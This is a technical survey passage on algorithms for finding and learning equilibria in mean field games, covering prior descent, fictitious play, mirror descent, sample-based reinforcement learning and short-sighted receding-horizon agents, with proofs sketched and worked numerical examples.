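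High temperatures make the iteration converge but move the result away from the Nash equilibrium. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, the iteration converges only for $\alpha$ above about 0.47. At that temperature, 63% of agents go left, compared with 75% at the Nash equilibrium, and exploitability is 0.09. This is lower than the coin toss's exploitability of 0.25, but plain iteration cannot converge any closer to the Nash equilibrium at any temperature. Raising the temperature also doesn't help if the aim is to describe agents who choose with $\alpha = 0.25$, since it gives the equilibrium of a different population.

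A contraction has only one fixed point, so in a game with several Nash equilibria the guarantee can hold only at temperatures where a single softened equilibrium remains. The version of the left-or-right game in which agents want company has three equilibria at $\alpha = 0.25$, so the guarantee does not apply. The iteration still converges, with either 98% or 2% of agents going left, depending on which side had the majority at the start.

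In the taxi game, Cui and Koeppl found no temperature that gave both convergence and a good policy. Most states there require one specific action, so a nearly uniform policy does very badly, with an exploitability of about 35. They also noticed that runs that had not converged sometimes passed through policies with lower exploitability than the converged ones. An analyst could stop the run at one of these policies, but would need a way to recognize it.

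### Prior descent

A high temperature keeps agents close to the prior policy, which does little harm if the prior is already good. Cui and Koeppl's prior descent is based on this idea. It solves the game at a temperature where the iteration converges, then solves it again with the solution as the new prior.

In the left-or-right game, the odds of going left in the new solution are the old odds times $\exp(d/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the advantage of left over right. The solution stops changing only at the Nash equilibrium, where $d = 0$. With $b = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the share going left is 58%, 64%, 67%, 70% and 71% in the first five solutions and 74% in the tenth. Plain iteration solves each of these problems easily, but with a uniform prior it could never get this close to the Nash equilibrium.

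Cui and Koeppl tested prior descent in their epidemic game, changing the prior every 100 iterations. With a uniform prior, the lowest exploitability at any temperature was about 0.281. Prior descent reduced it to about 0.068. For comparison, each step of infection reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the game lasts 50 steps.

A temperature that worked for the uniform prior did not always work for later priors, and some runs at a fixed temperature had still not converged after 1,000 rounds. Cui and Koeppl therefore raised the temperature by a constant factor after each change of prior. They reasoned that a good prior is hard to improve on, and that a higher temperature keeps the next solution near it. In the limit of infinite temperature the solution is the prior itself, so there is always a temperature at which the result is not much worse than before. Searching for that temperature after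 each change would take a lot of computation. The constant factor avoids the search, but it is only a rule of thumb. In their left-or-right and rock-paper-scissors games, a fixed temperature was enough to reach the exact equilibrium.

### Fictitious play

In the cycle of best responses, agents react only to the previous round. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced for ordinary games in 1951, agents respond to the average of all past rounds. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0$ and a first guess of 60% left, agents all go right, which lowers the average share going left to 30%. They then all go left, and the average rises to 53%. The next averages are 40%, 52% and 43%. Each new round carries less weight than the last, so the swings shrink, and exploitability after $k$ rounds is at most about $0.4/k$.

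Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, worked out the method for games with several time steps. Let $\pi^k$ be the best response in round $k$ and $\mu^k$ the mean field it produces. The average mean field is

$$\bar\mu^k_t = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\bar\mu^{k-1}_t + \frac{1}{k}\,\mu^k_t,$$

and the policy that produces it is

$$\bar\pi^k_t(u \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mu^i_t(x)\, \pi^i_t(u \mid x)}{\sum_{i} \mu^i_t(x)}.$$

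The second formula weights each past policy by the share of agents it brought to state $x$. If 10% of agents reached $x$ in one round and all chose A, and 30% reached it in another round and all chose B, the average policy chooses A at $x$ with probability 1/4.

This averaging relies on transitions that do not depend on the population. Otherwise, the average policy may not produce the average mean field, so agents would be responding to a crowd that their own average behaviour does not create. The convergence proof also requires monotone rewards that are the sum of two parts, one depending on the state and action and the other on the state and the crowd. It treats the rounds as continuous, with a learning time $\tau$ that is separate from the time steps inside the game. Under these assumptions, Perrin and colleagues proved that exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\tau$. The result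 also covers games in which a common shock, such as the weather, affects all agents.

They only conjectured a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the algorithm with separate rounds, but in their experiments with the model known, exploitability fell faster, roughly as $1/k$, in both games they tested. One was a version of the beach game in which people walk for 15 steps along a shore with 100 places. The other was a game with 100 states and 30 steps in which agents want to stay near the average position.

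Cui and Koeppl also tried a similar method outside these assumptions. It reached the exact equilibrium in their left-or-right game but failed in the epidemic game, where transitions depend on the share of agents who are infected, and in their rock-paper-scissors game, whose weights make the rewards non-monotone. Adding entropy to fictitious play gave better results in both of the latter games.

### Why averaging works for regularised equilibria

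Eich and colleagues proved the $1/\tau$ rate for entropy-regularised equilibria. Let $\bar\pi^\tau$ be the average policy at learning time $\tau$, and measure how much one agent could gain in the regularised objective:

$$\mathcal{E}_\alpha(\tau) = \max_{\hat\pi} J_\alpha(\hat\pi, \bar\pi^\tau) - J_\alpha(\bar\pi^\tau, \bar\pi^\tau).$$

The best response, the rewards, and the average policy all change as learning proceeds. By the envelope theorem, the change in the best response has no first-order effect on $\mathcal{E}_\alpha$, because a small movement away from a maximum barely changes the value.

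The rewards change because the average crowd does. The difference this makes to $\mathcal{E}_\alpha$ depends on where the best response $\mu^*$ puts more or fewer agents than the average $\bar\mu$:

$$\sum_t \sum_x \big(\mu^*_t(x) - \bar\mu_t(x)\big)\, \frac{d}{d\tau} r_t(x, \bar\mu_t) = \tau \sum_t \sum_x \frac{d\bar\mu_t(x)}{d\tau}\, \frac{d}{d\tau} r_t(x, \bar\mu_t) \le 0.$$

The equality holds because the average moves toward the best response at rate $1/\tau$. The inequality follows from monotonicity, which means that the states that gain agents become less rewarding on balance. An agent who switches to the best response moves toward those states, so the change in rewards cannot increase its gain from switching.

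Finally, the average policy itself moves toward the best response. The regularised objective is concave in the shares of agents in each state and action, so covering a small fraction of the way closes at least that fraction of the gap. Putting the three effects together gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}_\alpha}{d\tau} \le -\frac{\mathcal{E}_\alpha}{\tau}.$$

The product $\tau \mathcal{E}_\alpha$ therefore never increases, so $\mathcal{E}_\alpha(\tau) \le \mathcal{E}_\alpha(1)/\tau$. Perrin and colleagues' proof for exact best responses has the same structure. Eich and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the envelope theorem needs some regularisation, because the best response can otherwise jump.

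The proofs for the logit and Boltzmann equilibria were left to future work. In games where only one decision matters, the result for the regularised equilibrium already covers both, since the three equilibria coincide. The argument does not extend to games with several steps, because it assumes from the start that agents maximise one objective for the whole game, whereas quantal response agents only respond noisily to the values they perceive at each step. The result also does not cover transitions that depend on the population.

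A further gap separates the theorem from the algorithm that Eich and colleagues actually ran. Instead of giving all past rounds equal weight, it keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the old average in every round and adds $1 - \beta$ of the new mean field. With exact best responses the swings would never die out completely, because the newest round always has the same weight. With softened responses they can. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0$, the slope at the equilibrium becomes $\beta - (1-\beta)/(2\alpha)$, and the iteration converges if

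$$\alpha > \frac{1-\beta}{2(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.013. Averaging leaves the equilibria unchanged, so an analyst can compute the equilibrium of agents with $\alpha = 0.25$, or come very close to the Nash equilibrium. At high temperatures, averaging only slows convergence. At $\alpha = 1$, plain iteration halves the error in each round, while averaging reduces it by 7.5%.

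### Mirror descent

Online mirror descent avoids best responses altogether. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, keep a running score for each action in each state. In every round they compute the action values of the current policy, add $\eta$ times those values to the scores, and take the softmax of the scores as the new policy. This has the same effect as

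$$\pi^{k+1}_t(u \mid x) \propto \pi^k_t(u \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi^k}_t(x,u)\big),$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how far the policy moves. In the left-or-right game, one such round is the same as a single round of prior descent with $\alpha = 1/\eta$. Mirror descent simply changes the prior every time, without waiting for the inner problem to converge.

Despite the softmax, the policy can stop changing only where all the actions it still uses are equally good, because a better action's score keeps growing relative to a worse one's. The following table gives the percentage of agents going left in the game with $b = 0.5$, starting from 60%. The Nash equilibrium is 75%. For fictitious play, the table gives the averages.

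| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best responses | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Softmax, α = 0.25 | 60 | 77 | 46 | 91 | 22 | 99 | 13 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 60 | 57 | 59 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Fictitious play | 60 | 80 | 53 | 65 | 72 | 77 | 69 |
| Mirror descent, η = 1 | 60 | 67 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 |

Perolat and colleagues proved convergence for a continuous flow of rounds, again with transitions that do not depend on the population. They needed strict monotonicity, which means that the monotonicity sum is negative whenever two populations behave differently. The proof tracks the relative entropy of the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ with respect to the current policy $\pi$, averaged over the states that agents visit in equilibrium. Its rate of change is the monotonicity sum plus $J(\pi, \pi^*) - J(\pi^*, \pi^*)$, which cannot be positive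 because $\pi^*$ is a best response to its own mean field. The relative entropy therefore keeps falling until the policy reaches the equilibrium.

The theorem gives no rate, although a table by Yardim and colleagues lists one of order $1/\varepsilon$ for the method. It also gives no limit on the step size when the rounds are separate. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, the policy converges for $\eta$ up to about 5.3 and overshoots beyond that.

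In the experiments of Perolat and colleagues, mirror descent converged much faster than fictitious play. They used it on games with up to $10^{11}$ states, four or five orders of magnitude more than in earlier results. Mirror descent stores only the scores and the current policy, and it evaluates a policy at each step, which is easier than finding a best response to a crowd, as fictitious play does.

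### Convergence without averaging

Fictitious play brings only the average policy close to equilibrium. In the left-or-right game, the latest best response still sends everyone to one side, however many rounds have passed. The average policy is hard to obtain when policies are represented by neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms whose latest policy converges, a property called last-iterate convergence.

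*Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* proves that the policies of prior descent, which it studies under another name, approach the set of Nash equilibria if rewards are monotone and Lipschitz continuous, transitions ignore the population, and the first policy gives every action positive probability. In each outer round, the method finds the regularised equilibrium relative to the current prior and makes it the next prior. Monotonicity need not be strict, so the game may have many equilibria. The relative entropy from any equilibrium to the current policy never rises, and in each round it falls by at least the amount by which the new policy earns less than the equilibrium policy against the equilibrium crowd. Because a policy's reward against a fixed crowd is a polynomial in its probabilities, this shortfall cannot be tiny while the policy is far from every equilibrium, so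 the policies cannot stall along the way. The result does not cover the epidemic game in which Cui and Koeppl used prior descent.

Each outer round requires a regularised equilibrium, and mirror descent can find one if it pulls the policy slightly back toward the prior $q$ in each step:

$$\pi^{k+1}_t(u \mid x) \propto q_t(u \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi^k_t(u \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, Q_t(x,u)\big).$$

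Here $Q$ includes the penalties for departing from the prior at later steps. If $\eta$ is small enough, each round multiplies the relative entropy to the regularised equilibrium by at most $1 - \alpha\eta/2$. With $\alpha = \eta = 0.1$, this bound gives a tenfold reduction in about 460 rounds. A lower temperature brings the regularised equilibrium closer to Nash but weakens the convergence guarantee, so the earlier trade-off partly remains.

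In practice one stops the inner rounds early. The paper reports experiments with this combined method but proves no convergence rate for it. In the beach game with walking, exploitability levelled off when the prior stayed fixed and kept falling when the method updated it.

*Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) studies games in which agents affect one another with different strengths, as in a network. It too proves that the latest policy converges under monotonicity and regularisation. Its bound on the number of rounds needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the regularised mirror descent above.

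More recent work extends these ideas to other kinds of game. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) studies agents who only decide when to quit, and proves that two forms of fictitious play converge to the regularised equilibrium. One proof assumes monotonicity, and the other replaces it with different conditions on the game. *Extragradient methods for mean field games of controls* (2026) studies continuous-time games in which agents react to one another's actions as well as their positions. An extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the incentives there, and uses them for the real step from the original point, which counteracts the tendency to overshoot. The latest iterate converges exponentially fast under one strong form of monotonicity, but it is not yet known whether it also does so when the strong condition applies to agents' positions.

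All of these proofs still need the game to have some structure. They replace averaging with either a trial step or a pull toward a prior, and strict monotonicity with weaker forms, but none of the monotone results cover games in which agents prefer to be near one another.

### Three test games

Eich and colleagues compared plain iteration and averaging at $\alpha = 1$ in three games. They tracked progress by measuring how much a policy would change in one more round, which is zero exactly at the equilibrium they sought. Ordinary exploitability would be unsuitable because it stays positive at a softened equilibrium.

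Their epidemic game differs slightly from Cui and Koeppl's. Only 10% of agents start infected, and an infected agent recovers with probability 0.4 at each step. The infection probabilities are the same, and agents still lose 1 per step while infected and 0.5 per step while keeping their distance, here called quarantine.

The printed rules give a susceptible agent in quarantine a reward of $-1.5$, which looks like a mistake because it includes the loss from an infection that the agent does not have. Cui and Koeppl's version uses $-0.5$. With $-1.5$, no agent would quarantine in a Nash equilibrium, and the game would be trivial. If nobody quarantines, infection rises to about 51% and stays there, which gives a susceptible agent a 41% risk of infection. An infection lasts 2.5 steps on average, so avoiding that risk can never be worth more than about 1.03. With $-0.5$, quarantine becomes worthwhile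 in the middle of a long game once about 49% are infected, so a few agents use it.

The random games have 100 states, 10 actions and 10 time steps. The transition probabilities for each step and the table of basic rewards are random. Agents in state $x$ also receive $-\log \mu_t(x)$, which is larger when the state is less crowded. The third game is the modified rock-paper-scissors, in which moves to crowded states often fail.

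| Game | Transitions depend on the crowd | Rewards monotone | Plain iteration | Averaging, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | yes | yes, since they ignore the crowd | converges | converges |
| Random | no | yes | converges | converges |
| Rock, paper, scissors | yes | yes, but the sum is always zero | does not converge | converges |

The results were the same for the logit, Boltzmann and regularised equilibria. Plain iteration was faster where both methods converged. Only the random games satisfy the assumptions of the averaging theorem, so the evidence that averaging works in the other two is only experimental.

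A temperature of 1 is low for rock, paper, scissors because the rewards are large, with weights of up to 10. With these rewards, the difficulty appears even when the game is played for a single round. If too many agents choose rock, too many choose paper in the next iteration, then scissors, and the errors circle around the equilibrium. At $\alpha = 1$ each plain iteration multiplies a small error by about 2.5, and the errors shrink only at temperatures above 3.3. With $\beta = 0.95$ the population moves only a twentieth of the way toward each new response, so the errors still circle but shrink by about 4% per iteration.

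## Learning the equilibria from samples

The algorithms so far require the rewards $r$ and the transition probabilities $p$. Reinforcement learning instead uses samples, in which the learner takes an action and observes the reward and the next state. In a mean field game, the learner has to estimate the action values and the mean field, which depend on each other. The usual solution is to hold the population fixed while learning the values, which is possible in a computer simulation but not with a real crowd.

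### Two estimates that disturb each other

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, keeps a table of estimated action values. If action $u$ in state $x$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $x'$, the learner updates one entry:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(x,u) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u')\Big).$$

The step size $\eta$ is the weight of the new sample, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. This version is for games without a last step, so the values do not depend on time. Over many updates, an average of the samples replaces the sum over next states in the Bellman recursion.

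The average is meaningful only if all samples come from the same decision problem. In the epidemic game, a susceptible agent that goes out catches the disease with probability 0.49 when 60% of the population is infected, and 0.08 when 10% is. A learner with equally many samples from both situations would estimate the risk at 0.28, which is wrong for both. The learner also cannot determine the mean field first, because the mean field depends on the policy that agents will derive from the values.

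### Freezing the population

Guo and colleagues introduced a scheme with two loops:

1. Hold the population fixed and run Q-learning, typically for thousands of updates.
2. Turn the estimated values into a softmax policy.
3. Let the simulator move the population one step under this policy, and return to the first step with the new population.

Softmax keeps small errors in the estimates from causing large changes in behaviour. If estimated values of 1 and 1 become 1 and 0.999, exact maximisation goes from an even split to the first action alone, while softmax barely changes. Guo and colleagues wanted to approximate a Nash equilibrium, so they needed a temperature low enough to keep softmax close to exact maximisation. The required temperature depends on the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which can be arbitrarily small for some populations. They therefore replaced the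 population after each round with the nearest one on a finite grid, where the smallest gap is positive.

Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm on a repeated advertising auction with ten budget levels and ten possible bids, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the algorithm settled after about ten outer rounds. When it used exact maximisation instead, the population fluctuated even with 10,000 inner updates per round. They also compared the learned values with values computed from the known model. The relative difference was 21% with 1,000 inner updates per round and 10% with 5,000, but going to 10,000 hardly reduced it further.

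The paper's convergence theorem assumes, as part of a contraction condition, that exact best responses change gradually with the population. With finitely many actions, best responses normally jump, so the assumption fails in most games where the population affects the best action. Later work instead applies the contraction condition to the softened responses that the algorithm uses.

### Rewards averaged over an endless game

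In October 2026, Akbaş and colleagues proved such a result for agents who maximise their long-run average reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of their policy. This objective suits people who face the same decision repeatedly and care as much about later rewards as about early ones. It lacks the discount factor that makes the Bellman recursion a contraction in discounted games.

Their replacement is a minorisation condition. For each state $x'$, take the smallest probability of moving there, over all current states, actions and populations, and add these minima up:

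$$\theta = \sum_{x'} \min_{x,u,\mu} p(x' \mid x,u,\mu).$$

The condition requires $\theta > 0$, so at every step the next state has probability $\theta$ of coming from one common distribution, regardless of the agent's current state and action. The effects of past decisions therefore fade.

The soft recursion for average reward is

$$\rho + Q(x,u) = r(x,u,\mu) + \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x,u,\mu)\;\alpha \log \sum_{u'} \exp\!\left(Q(x',u')/\alpha\right),$$

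where $\rho$ is the best achievable average, including the entropy bonus. If some $Q$ solves this equation, so does $Q$ plus any constant. Softmax ignores such constants, so Akbaş and colleagues measure errors by their span, the largest error minus the smallest. One round of the recursion multiplies the span of the difference between two tables by at most $1-\theta$. The common part of the transitions adds the same amount to every entry and drops out, which leaves only the remaining probability $1-\theta$.

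The equilibrium result needs two more constants. Let $K$ bound how strongly transition probabilities react to changes in the state, the action and the population, and let $L$ do the same for rewards. Each outer round solves the soft recursion at the current population and moves the population one step under the resulting softmax policy. This brings any two populations closer by a factor of at most

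$$K + \frac{K L(\theta + K)}{\alpha\,\theta^2} + (1-\theta).$$

The first term arises because a different crowd changes the transitions, and the second because it changes the policy. The third is the part of the original difference that survives one step of movement. The sum is below 1 if $K < \theta$ and

$$\alpha > \frac{K L (\theta + K)}{\theta^2(\theta - K)}.$$

The equilibrium population is then unique, and the iteration converges to it geometrically. The policy is also unique in every state the population occupies. This threshold does not grow with the length of the game, unlike the thresholds for games of fixed length. But a high temperature removes only the second term, so if $K \ge \theta$, the proof fails even for agents who choose almost at random.

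### How many samples the guarantee requires

To learn the values from samples, Akbaş and colleagues query the simulator once for every state-action pair in each iteration, keeping the population frozen throughout. They use the Q-learning update without discounting and with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. They also subtract an offset, such as the current value of one chosen entry, to keep the whole table from drifting up or down.

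With $d$ pairs of states and actions, step sizes $4/(\theta(n+n_0))$ and a large enough $n_0$, the error after $n$ iterations satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sp}(Q_n - Q^*)^2\big] \le \sqrt{e}\;\mathrm{sp}(Q_0-Q^*)^2\Big(\frac{n_0}{n+n_0}\Big)^2 + \frac{8192\,e^2 \log d}{\theta^3}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sp}(Q^*)^2}{n+n_0},$$

where $\mathrm{sp}$ is the span. The squared error therefore falls as $1/n$. The temperature appears nowhere in the constants, because the log-sum-exp never magnifies errors in its inputs. It matters only when softmax turns values into a policy, which multiplies the bound on the squared error by $1/(4\alpha^2)$.

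The full algorithm also estimates the transition probabilities, using $N$ fresh samples for each state and action in every outer round. With fixed sample sizes, the error in the population falls geometrically, then levels off at order $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{N}$. If the sample sizes grow geometrically from round to round, the error keeps falling. Since the last rounds account for most of the samples, halving the error takes about four times as many samples in total.

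### The routing game

Akbaş and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of a communication network. Each user has a good or bad connection and chooses between a stable route and a cheap one. The table gives the price of each route and the probability that the next connection is good, before congestion.

| | Stable route | Cheap route |
|---|---|---|
| Connection now good | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Connection now bad | 0.82 | 0.68 |
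| Price | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Congestion is the share of users with a bad connection. It lowers all four probabilities by 0.15 times that share and every reward by 0.4 times it. A good connection is worth 1. These numbers give $\theta = 0.68$, $K = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, so the threshold for $\alpha$ is 0.793. At $\alpha = 2$, the contraction factor is 0.71.

The exact iteration converged in 20 rounds. In equilibrium, 23.8% of users have a bad connection. Users choose between the routes almost at random, taking the stable one 47.2% of the time when their connection is good and 48.1% when it is bad. The average regularised reward is 1.71, of which about 1.38 is the entropy bonus. A single user who always took the cheap route would raise their ordinary reward from about 0.32 to 0.42 per step.

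In the learning experiments, the population error levelled off at about 0.04 with 100 inner iterations and 100 transition samples for each state and action, at 0.012 with 1,000 of each, and at 0.0037 with 10,000 of each. Each tenfold increase reduced this error by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, as the theory predicts. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than these results. For this game, it ensures a typical error of a tenth of the span of $Q^*$ only after about 27 million iterations, and it requires $n_0$ to be at least 30,681, whereas the experiments with the full algorithm used $n_0 = 100$.

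The game is a weak test of the feedback between values and population. Congestion adds the same amount to every action value, so it never changes the difference in value between the two routes. Users therefore have the same best policy against every population, as in the mean field prisoner's dilemma. Without the entropy bonus, they would always take the better route, and repeated exact best responses would not oscillate. The experiment confirms how sampling errors shrink, but learning in this game did not require a high temperature to converge.

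### From a simulator to a single path

Both two-loop methods need a simulator that accepts any population as input. An analyst with a computer model of traffic can estimate how long a trip would take if half the drivers stayed at home, but a driver can only observe how long it takes in the actual traffic.

*Oracle-Free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games Along a Single Sample Path* (Zaman, Koppel and colleagues, 2022) reduces this requirement. Its learner follows one agent through a single unbroken run. It counts the agent's moves between states to estimate the transition probabilities, and uses these to update its estimate of the mean field. It also runs Q-learning on the same data and gradually moves its policy toward the softmax of the learned values. Because these updates happen together, the decision problem keeps changing during learning. To limit this effect, the method divides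 the run into episodes and quickly shrinks the policy and mean-field updates within each one. Across episodes, the policy changes faster than the mean field.

The theorem concerns the Boltzmann equilibrium. It assumes that the softened loop is a contraction and that an agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps each, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples in total. In an experiment on a five-by-five grid, where agents wanted to reach a few attractive squares but avoid crowds, the estimates settled after 300 episodes of 50,000 steps. They also settled in a version that violates the second assumption, where agents could leave three of the squares but never return.

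The method depends on a simulator more than its title suggests. The algorithm generates each transition and reward using the learner's current estimate of the population. A real population would not adjust to match that estimate, so the learner still needs an environment that does.

### Many agents learning at once

If many agents learn together, they are the population, so nobody has to simulate it. Zaman and colleagues describe one such algorithm, which Yardim and others published in 2022. Each of $N$ agents learns from its own experience and adjusts its policy by a form of mirror descent. The agents come within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ time steps, apart from a bias of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ that arises because a finite population fluctuates. Reducing this bias to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ agents, so the total number of samples is again of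 order $1/\varepsilon^4$. The agents collect these samples in parallel, which takes much less time than collecting them along a single path.

This result also assumes contraction and requires the population to settle down under every fixed policy. Zaman and colleagues point out that the population can fail to settle down in congestion games. For example, if all agents always move to a neighbouring place, the crowd can alternate between two patterns forever.

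Without such a design, agents that learn independently may not end up near an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues tested bidders who each ran their own learning algorithm and ignored the others. They measured error as how much a bidder could still gain by switching to a best response, roughly as a fraction of what that response would earn. With 20 bidders, the average error was 0.220, compared with 0.101 when bidders also tracked the average bid of the others and 0.065 for the two-loop algorithm. Adding bidders increased the error of the first two methods and reduced that of the third. These results come from one auction with particular learning rules.

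### Actor-critic methods

Q-learning estimates the value of optimal play and derives a policy from it. An actor-critic method instead maintains a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how well that policy does (the critic). It uses the critic's estimates to choose the direction in which to improve the actor.

*Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow* (Zhou, Zhou and Hu, 2025) adds the population as a third component that changes together with the actor and critic. The games have continuous time and states, and agents choose a continuous control, such as an acceleration. The critic moves toward the true value of the current policy, and the actor follows the critic's gradient. The population moves toward the distribution that the current policy would produce, along the path that requires the least transport of probability.

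They prove that the combined error falls exponentially if the critic is fast enough compared with the actor and the population is slow enough. The ratios between the speeds can stay fixed, whereas many earlier methods needed widely separated learning rates. The theorem assumes a unique equilibrium and an objective that curves downward in the control, so that the best control is unique and changes smoothly. It also assumes that the policy and population stay within fixed bounds during learning, which is not true in some games. For example, suppose the best response to an average position of $m$ is to aim for $2m$. Zero is the only equilibrium, but a population that starts to the right of it keeps moving right regardless of the learning speeds.

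In the experiments, neural networks represented the actor, the critic and the population. In a model of lending between banks, the method took 18 minutes on one graphics card, with an error of 2.5% in the control. In a trading game, it took 20 minutes and the error was 3.7%. A model of flocking birds with six-dimensional states took three hours. There is no known formula for that model's solution, but the result closely matched that of an earlier numerical method. The method trains on simulated paths, but it still requires a known model because the actor's update uses derivatives of the costs and the equations of motion.

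Akbaş and colleagues cite another actor-critic method, by Zeng and others, that has weaker requirements. It applies to average-reward games without regularisation and learns along a single path, under a structural condition that allows several equilibria.

### Deep networks in place of tables

Neural networks can handle games with too many states to store in a table, but they add approximation errors. In Cui and Koeppl's taxi game, no temperature they tried made deep Q-learning both converge and produce a good policy.

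Later deep methods have mostly replaced best responses with fictitious play or mirror descent. Mirror descent uses the sum of all past action values, which with neural networks would mean storing every past network. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a single network on values that include a penalty for departing from the previous policy. Because the previous policy reflects the earlier values, the new network learns their sum implicitly.

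The network also takes the current population as an input, so one policy can work for several starting distributions. The algorithm stores and reuses past experience so that the network does not forget one distribution while training on another. In the experiments, agents had to spread out over one large room or four connected ones. Wu and colleagues report better convergence than with four other deep methods, including a version of fictitious play that also observes the population, but they leave a proof of convergence to future work. Agents in these games try to avoid one another, which generally favours mirror descent. The results therefore do not show that the algorithm would succeed in the taxi game, where crowding also affects whether agents can move.

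### An analyst's computation or a population's learning

The two-loop scheme is a way for an analyst to compute an equilibrium, but a real population would not stay fixed while its members tried every action thousands of times. The scheme might still approximate a population in which individuals learn quickly but only a few change their behaviour at a time, so that the population as a whole changes slowly.

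The relative speeds also affect which solution the learner reaches. Zaman and colleagues note that if the mean field changes faster than the policy, the same kind of algorithm solves a cooperative problem instead. The mean field then follows every change in the learner's policy, so the learner finds the policy that is best when everyone adopts it. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, that policy would send 62.5% of agents left, compared with 75% at the Nash equilibrium. A single person in a large population has no such influence, so a description of individual learning has to let the mean field change more slowly than the policy.

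Independent learning by $N$ agents comes closest to describing a population, because each agent responds only to what happens to it, and the crowd the agents face results from their own choices. But the guarantee holds only when all agents run the same algorithm with suitable step sizes, in a game where the softened loop is a contraction. It doesn't cover people who learn at different speeds or by different rules.

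Agents who learn from experience have a reason to randomise that agents who know the game lack, because they will never discover that an estimate was wrong unless they keep trying actions that look bad. A simulator that samples every action makes this unnecessary, while the single-path method adds extra randomness to the softmax policy for this purpose. The temperature could therefore represent exploration as well as error. However, a sensible learner would explore less as its estimates improved, whereas a fixed temperature keeps agents equally random however long they have played.

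## Agents who plan only a few steps ahead

The agents so far, however noisy their choices, weigh the consequences of an action to the end of the game. People and many machines often plan less far ahead. Engineers often control a system by computing the best plan for a short period, carrying out only its first step, and then planning again from the system's new state. They call this model predictive control. They also call it receding-horizon control, because each new plan ends later than the last. Eich and colleagues use the same idea to describe short-sighted agents in a mean field game.

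### A new game at every step

In a receding-horizon equilibrium, an agent at time $t$ counts only the rewards of the current step and the next $H$ steps. All agents do this, so at time $t$ they play a short game among themselves. Let $\mu_{t,t'}$ be the mean field that agents at time $t$ expect at time $t'$. If everyone else plans to use $\pi$, an agent that plans to use $\hat\pi$ expects

$$J^H_t(\hat\pi, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{\min(T-1,\,t+H)} r(x_{t'}, u_{t'}, \mu_{t,t'})\right].$$

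An equilibrium of this window is a plan that maximises $J^H_t$ when everyone else follows it too. The windows form a chain:

1. At $t=0$, agents start from $\mu_0$ and find an equilibrium for steps 0 to $H$.
2. They all carry out the first action of that plan, which moves the population to $\mu_{0,1}$, and discard the rest.
3. At $t=1$, they start from $\mu_{1,1} = \mu_{0,1}$ and find an equilibrium for steps 1 to $H+1$, and so on.

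The policy that agents follow consists of the first step of each plan. If $H$ is at least $T-1$, the first window covers the whole game, and the result is an ordinary equilibrium.

Inside each window, agents can maximise exactly, choose with random error or gain from randomising. In the logit version, they choose by a softmax over action values computed as before, except that the backward recursion starts at the end of the window, with value zero beyond it. The temperature $\alpha$ then sets how often agents misjudge their options, and $H$ sets how far ahead they look.

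### An investment that pays off too late

Suppose that agents decide at $t=0$ whether to invest. Investing costs 1 immediately and pays $3(1-m)$ two steps later, where $m$ is the fraction who invest. With $H=2$ or more, agents see the payment and invest until it equals the cost, so $3(1-m) = 1$ and two thirds of them invest. With $H=1$, they see the cost but not the payment, so nobody invests. At $t=1$ they can see the payment, but they can no longer invest.

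An agent that invested alone would gain 2, so the exploitability of the short-sighted population is 2. Yet its average reward is zero, the same as with full look-ahead, where competition among investors uses up the whole gain. Noise changes the two populations differently:

| α | Investing, H = 1 | Average reward | Investing, H ≥ 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
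| 0.25 | 2% | 0.04 | 62% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.32 | 57% | 0.16 |
| infinite | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the short-sighted agents do better than the far-sighted ones. Some short-sighted agents invest by mistake, and few enough do so for the investment to yield a good return. The highest possible average payoff is 0.33, when a third of the population invests.

Short sight and noise have different effects here. With $H \ge 2$, at least half the agents invest at every temperature, so a lower share would be evidence of short sight, if the rest of the model is right. A share of half or more would not prove that everyone looks ahead. If a third of the agents have $H=1$ and never invest, the other two thirds all invest, which gives the same outcome as if everyone were far-sighted.

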